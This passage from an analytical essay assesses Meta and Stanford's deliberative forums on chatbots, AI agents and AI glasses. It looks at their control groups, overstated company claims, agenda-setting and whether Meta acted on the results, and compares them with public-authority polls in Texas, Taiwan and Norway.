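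Part of the measured effect may also reflect the participants' interest in the subject rather than deliberation. Everyone in both groups had expressed interest in deliberating, which makes the groups more comparable than volunteers and strangers would be. But only 39 percent of the people invited took part, whereas 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants were probably keener on the subject than the controls.

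Researchers usually deal with this by comparing everyone they invited, including those who stayed away, with everyone they assigned to the control group. That comparison isn't possible for the forum because the organisers sent the second survey only to invitees who had attended.

### Positive views of AI and the 20.5 percent claim

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries: from 78 to 82 percent in Brazil, 56 to 61 in Germany, 66 to 75 in Spain and 50 to 54 in the United States. Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, credited the deliberations for the rise in the company's April 2024 announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab also saw the rise as a sign of the value of informed discussion.

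They may be right, but the April 2024 report doesn't test their claim. It compares participants with the control group only on the 36 proposals, and gives figures on AI's impact only for participants. The American control group's views on past conversations moved by more than a third of a point without deliberation, so a rise of four or five percentage points among participants is not enough to show that deliberation had an effect.

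Broxmeyer also writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". The figure appears to come from a knowledge question in which participants had to choose the correct meaning of "hallucination", a chatbot's false or made-up output. The share of German participants who got it right rose from 39.5 to 60.0 percent, a gain of 20.5 percentage points. This shows that people learned a definition, not that they changed their views on how chatbots should behave. The largest national shift on any of the proposals was a 16.1-point rise in American opposition to using past conversations without telling the user.

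The same announcement overstates another result. Broxmeyer reports that agreement with using past conversations, as long as people are informed, rose as a result of the deliberations, but it fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. In the United States, the average rose by 0.09 points among both participants and controls. Spain was the only country where support rose significantly more than in the control group. The version that also let users delete their history gained support in all four countries, but Broxmeyer leaves out that condition.

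Some of the change in the percentages came from people who previously had no opinion. German support for making informational chatbots predictable rose from 63 to 75 percent, while opposition stayed at about 10 percent and the share answering "don't know" fell from 14 to 3 percent. This counts in the method's favour, because helping people form an opinion is one of the purposes of a Deliberative Poll. But an announcement that reports only the rise in support doesn't distinguish between people forming an opinion and people changing their minds.

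### The 2024 forum on AI agents

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey on AI agents. It had 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and 1,033 controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). As in 2023, each country had a separate sample.

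The participants discussed 19 proposals, and their answers resembled those of the earlier forum. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour and preferences, rather than have memory switched on by default or be asked only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering, and to tell users when they were responding to emotional cues. They were uncomfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users could not see what the agents were doing.

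*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. They also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. In 2023, by contrast, Brazilians, Germans and Americans had been divided over whether chatbots should be humanlike.

Views of AI became more positive in this forum too, but not equally. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives these percentages of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives:

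| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| India | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Stanford CDDRL describes the participants and controls as balanced in demographics and attitudes to AI, which would make comparing them more reliable than the 2023 German comparison. However, the Stanford and Meta summaries report what participants thought but not how the controls' views changed, so they don't show how much of the shift in any of the five countries came from deliberation.

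It is also less clear whom the participants represent. Stanford CDDRL calls them representative samples of the general population, but in describing the method it claims representativeness only for gender. The discussions were in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so a Nigerian who speaks only Hausa or a South African who speaks only Zulu could not have joined in. Such people probably differ from the participants in education and experience of AI.

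The preference for user control appeared again in November 2025, when 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that support for letting the wearer decide when the glasses process their surroundings and record rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent. Before deliberating, 38 percent of participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 50 percent of the 2023 sample at the same stage. After deliberating, 47 percent of the 2025 participants thought so.

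### A Norwegian experiment on AI in government

A Deliberative Poll held in Norway in 2022 tested more directly whether deliberation makes people more favourable to AI. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked about three possible uses of AI by the state: deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. Fishkin and Siu are co-authors, so the study is not independent of the Stanford lab.

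The paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives results for 118 people who deliberated about AI and 89 controls. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for the three uses rose 0.85 to 1.00 points more among those who deliberated than among the controls. The deliberators' average support for using AI in parole decisions, the least popular use, rose from 3.6 to 4.5, or from mild opposition to mild support. None of the controls' averages moved by more than 0.07 points, so deliberation accounts for almost all of the change.

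These effects are 14 to 17 percent of the length of the scale, while the largest effect in Meta's 2023 forum, the Brazilian one on past conversations, was about 11 percent. The difference may be because few Norwegians had thought about algorithms for settling refugees and so began with weaker opinions.

Arnesen and colleagues also started from a random draw of 24,001 people from the population, not an opt-in panel. Fewer than 1 percent took part. Official registers showed that participants were similar to non-participants in gender and income, but 61 percent had higher education, compared with 36 percent of non-participants, and they were more likely to have voted. Reweighting the sample by age, gender and county hardly changed the results, but the reweighting did not adjust for education or voting, the traits on which participants differed most from non-participants.

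The experiment makes it more plausible that deliberation caused some of the rise in positive views at Meta's forums. But its participants said whether the state should use AI for particular decisions after studying those decisions, while participants in Meta's forums said whether AI was good for their own lives. South African participants' answers to the question about their own lives barely changed after a weekend of deliberation on AI agents.

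## Who sets the questions, and what is done with the answers?

The sponsor of a Deliberative Poll can still have a great deal of power even when the poll has a representative sample, balanced materials and a well-matched control group. The sponsor chooses the questions and the population to be sampled, and later decides whether to act on the answers. When a company asks about its own products, all of these choices can affect its profits.

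### Choosing the questions and the countries

Meta considers a topic suitable for a Community Forum if it is significant, difficult and broad, with "broad" meaning that it affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* explains why: the company asked about underlying values so that it could return to the answers as the technology changed. But it is harder to hold a company to broad answers. Many different designs could satisfy a public that wants "transparency" about a chatbot's memory, including some that the participants would have disliked if they had seen them.

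A question can also be worded as if a decision had already been made. In November 2025 Meta and Stanford held a forum on wearable AI devices with about 550 people in the United States and India. One of its guiding questions was how expectations of privacy would evolve as wearables became "more ubiquitous". Participants could say whether AI glasses should record without being prompted, and whether users, companies or governments should make the rules. The US report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab includes no question about whether companies should sell the glasses at all. A company that has already decided to sell a product may reasonably ask only how it should work, but it can't cite the answers as public consent to the product.

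Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 chatbot forum and the five for the 2024 agent forum. Random assignment and weighting can't correct for this choice, because they work within each country. In the wearables forum, 68 percent of American participants wanted people to decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, and 39 percent wanted governments to decide. (They rated each option separately, so they could support both.) Indian participants slightly preferred to let governments decide, according to Stanford FSI's *Information Technology*, a news page from the institute that houses the lab. If the forum had been held only in the United States, its headline would have been about individual choice.

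Participants in the US wearables consultation weighed sharing their personal data in exchange for better AI products, which is probably the part of the agenda closest to Meta's business. The report gives no overall results for the data-sharing questions, and two of them appear only in a table that compares urban, suburban and rural participants. The report also describes a control group that completed both surveys, but it compares the two groups' opinions only before the event. Stanford, not Meta, wrote the report, and these gaps may be oversights.

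### The industry-wide forum of 2025

Sharing sponsorship among several companies should make it harder for any one of them to shape the agenda. In the same month as the wearables forum, the Stanford lab held an industry-wide forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It had 503 participants from the United States and India.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that several outside organisations vetted the briefing materials. Reviewers included the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also served on the expert panels. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, vetted the materials too. It had already announced its partnership with the forum in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, so it was checking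 the balance of an event it had helped to promote. The other reviewers reduce this concern, but the arrangement is weaker than the one for the Australian referendum poll, where the official campaigns on both sides had to accept the text.

Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks and wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also favoured agents that adapt to the user's culture but, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, wanted the agent to ask about that culture rather than infer it from location or language.

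These findings are hard to weigh because neither summary gives percentages or mentions a control group. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether 55 or 95 percent of participants wanted to approve an agent's purchases, or whether deliberation affected their views. Before the event, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* to make the findings public. Meta refers readers to a full report from Stanford, while Stanford's announcement lists Alice Siu at the lab as the contact for a full briefing.

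The companies didn't seem surprised by the findings. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards. She may well be right, but a result that confirms a company's existing priorities gives it no reason to change them.

Siu said that more companies would join a second forum later in 2026, but it is unclear whether that forum has taken place. A Stanford seminar notice describes a "recently completed" 2026 forum but links to an article about the November 2025 event, so the year is probably wrong. The lab's page for its July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists an industry-wide forum only for 2025.

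### Whether Meta acted on the answers

Uptake means that a consultation had a traceable effect on a decision. To trace that effect, an outsider would need to know what the company had planned beforehand and which result changed the plan. A company's statement that a forum "informed" its strategy doesn't establish uptake, because a team can read a report, agree with it and carry on as before.

Meta made no firm promise at the start beyond listening. When Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced the 2023 forum, he wrote of the need to "bring people into the process" of developing guardrails for AI, as Democracy Technologies reports. Davies (2023), writing about the 2022 metaverse forum for the British campaign group Connected by Data, noted that neither Stanford nor Meta had said anything about what Meta might do as a result. The briefing materials did not appear to be public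 either. Davies concluded that the forum had shown that people could deliberate about digital governance at scale, but had not shown that it gave them a powerful voice in decisions.

Meta has since said that the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech, to people who build virtual worlds on its Horizon platform. This is the best candidate in the series for a case where the results were used, because Meta names a feature that exists. However, Meta doesn't say which result led to the tool or whether its engineers were already working on it. The forum was also about bullying in private, members-only spaces, whereas Meta describes mute assist as a tool for public worlds. Participants' general support for monitoring could have encouraged the company to build it, but no one can check this unless Meta publishes its reasoning.

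Meta makes broader claims about the 2023 forum. It says the results helped shape "some of the most foundational choices" in the design of its AI products, including notices that tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, its approach to chatbot memory, and a decision to give AI agents "a more neutral user experience" by default. Meta gives no dates, names no product and cites no internal document.

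The decision about neutrality is the most concrete of these, but it does not obviously follow from the results. Majorities in all four countries accepted humanlike chatbots if users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Perhaps Meta does not use "neutral" to mean "less humanlike", or perhaps its designers gave more weight to participants' concern for vulnerable users, which Meta also mentions. Either could be a sensible use of the forum. But if a company can cite the same forum to support making a chatbot more or less humanlike, the citation is poor evidence that the forum changed the company's decision.

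On memory, Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Like Broxmeyer's announcement, Meta's account leaves out the version of the proposal that also let users delete their history. Whether Meta offered a delete button would have been easy to check. Meta could strengthen its case considerably by listing each proposal that won a majority and stating whether its products comply.

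### The case of romantic chatbots

Such a list would have had to include romance with chatbots. About three-quarters of participants in each country of the 2023 forum wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, and fewer than two in five would have allowed informed users to have romantic relationships with them.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say allowed them to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Reuters also reported that Meta had treated romantic overtures as a feature of its chatbots, which were open to users aged 13 and over. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

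The forum asked about users in general, so it produced no figure for public opinion on chatbots flirting with children. Participants who opposed romance for users in general would presumably have opposed it for children too. The comparison is more direct for adults, but the public's position is less clear, because most Brazilian participants also agreed that users should be free to do as they like within the law. Meta could have cited that answer to defend romantic role-play between adults and chatbots.

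The mismatch also does not show why Meta wrote the rules it did. The staff responsible may never have seen the forum's results, in which case the company lacked a way to get them to the right people. Or they may have seen the results and decided that other considerations mattered more, in which case the company owed the participants an explanation. Meta's account of the forum's influence includes neither the companionship limit nor a reason for departing from it.

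The episode still supports publishing results. Stanford released the percentages in 2024, so anyone could compare them with Meta's rules when the rules leaked. A similar check on AI agents would be much harder because the summaries of the industry-wide forum give little detail.

### Polls with a public authority behind them

Companies also paid for the Texas polls of the 1990s, so the sponsor's identity can't by itself explain why some polls have more effect than others. The Texas polls differed in that state regulators had required the consultation and would review the plans that followed. Each poll asked roughly 200 customers about options the companies could put in their plans, so a regulator could see whether a plan matched the customers' answers.

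Large investments followed the polls. *Listening to Customers*, a 2003 report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, credits them with helping bring about 1,000 megawatts of new renewable energy projects in Texas. In 1999 the state legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009, and in 2006 Texas overtook California as the leading state for wind power. The polls were only one cause. Texas has strong winds and plenty of open land, and federal tax credits made wind farms more profitable. But the polls gave companies and politicians evidence that customers would accept higher bills for renewable energy, which had been one of the main uncertainties.

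A more recent case is a Taiwanese poll on using AI to protect the integrity of online information, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab includes in its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers, and 447 people went on to deliberate online that March. Scam advertisements, some with AI-generated likenesses of celebrities, were a particular concern, and participants favoured giving large platforms more responsibility for checking what they carried. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires online platforms to verify advertisers and take down fraudulent advertisements.

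Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the poll, has credited it with helping to shape the law. The timing fits that account but doesn't prove it, since Taiwan had begun to tighten its rules on fraudulent investment advertising in 2023. As in Texas, the poll may have mattered most by showing politicians that a measure they were already considering had informed public support. Even so, outsiders can compare the statute with what the participants wanted, which nobody outside Meta can do with its "company strategy".

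A poll can ask about specific legal provisions even when no government sponsors it. In October 2025 the Stanford lab organised *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Drawing questions from a statute makes it easier to check later whether legislators followed the answers.

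Public bodies can also give up some control over the agenda. Officials in Snohomish County, Washington, asked residents how the county should use AI, and 40 randomly selected people deliberated over three weekends. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Because this was a civic assembly rather than a Deliberative Poll, participants did not have to keep to a questionnaire. The county still has to decide what to do with the recommendations, but voters can remove officials who ignore them, a power Meta's users do not have over its executives.

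### The argument over company sponsorship

Critics worry that a company can gain legitimacy from a deliberation without giving up any power. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine the purpose, design and consequences of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics' case is largely about the consequences. A company that selects the topic, pays for the event and is free to disregard the result can tell regulators and customers that it has consulted the public, whatever it does next.

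The sponsors expect a benefit of this kind. In its 2025 announcement of the industry-wide forum, Stanford said the forum would "help build trust and legitimacy with users" and improve "product market fit" (how well a product suits what customers want). There is nothing wrong with wanting to make products people like, but market research serves that purpose too, and nobody thinks a company shares power by doing it. The critics therefore object to the democratic language as much as to the event. Their objection differs from Lafont's, which is to letting a small group decide for everyone else, because the participants in these forums decide nothing.

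Defenders reply that the realistic alternative is often no public involvement. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* presents its work with Meta as a way for representative samples of users, "rather than elites", to help set the rules. Khalil (2024) argues in *Overcoming digital threats to democracy*, a paper for Australia's Lowy Institute, that digital rules often lack public legitimacy whether companies, regulators or politicians make them, and that deliberation could supply it. But Khalil means groups that make decisions, which is well beyond what Meta has offered.

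Defenders can also point to the design's independence. Stanford runs the deliberations, outside experts vet the materials, and the lab publishes the results, including those inconvenient for the sponsor. The romance figures show that this protection has some value. But it is incomplete, because it doesn't limit the sponsor's choice of topic or oblige the sponsor to respond, and publication has been uneven.

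Critics have a harder time answering the argument from geography, which is that a chatbot may have users in a hundred countries and no government has authority over all of them. Aviv Ovadya, who observed the metaverse forum and wrote about it for Wired, adds in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) that giving governments more control over platforms is also dangerous, because political leaders have an incentive to use it to stay in power. He proposes that companies instead commission representative deliberations from independent organisations. He calls Meta's 32-country forum "far from perfect", including in its democratic credentials, but a valuable first step that showed such processes can work if companies give them enough resources and power.

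Ovadya is not a neutral observer, since he advised OpenAI's programme of grants for democratic experiments and worked with Twitter on a pilot of his own. That pilot stalled when Twitter changed hands in 2022, which illustrates the critics' point that a consultation that depends on a company's goodwill can end when the company's owners change.

Some of his proposals would reduce this dependence. Companies could set aside money in advance for deliberations that meet agreed criteria. They could also copy Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a small citizens' body chooses the topics and a larger one deliberates on them. At Meta, this model would let members of the public put children's use of chatbots on the agenda even if the company did not want to discuss it. An obligation to answer each majority recommendation in public, with reasons for any refusal, would go further,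 though the company would still make the final decision.

Others want to take the process away from the companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the same OpenAI programme in 2023, argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask whether companies should build a product at all, a question they are unlikely to put to the public themselves. But it would still need a government or a company to carry out its conclusions, and neither would have a duty to do so, because the assembly would be independent of both.
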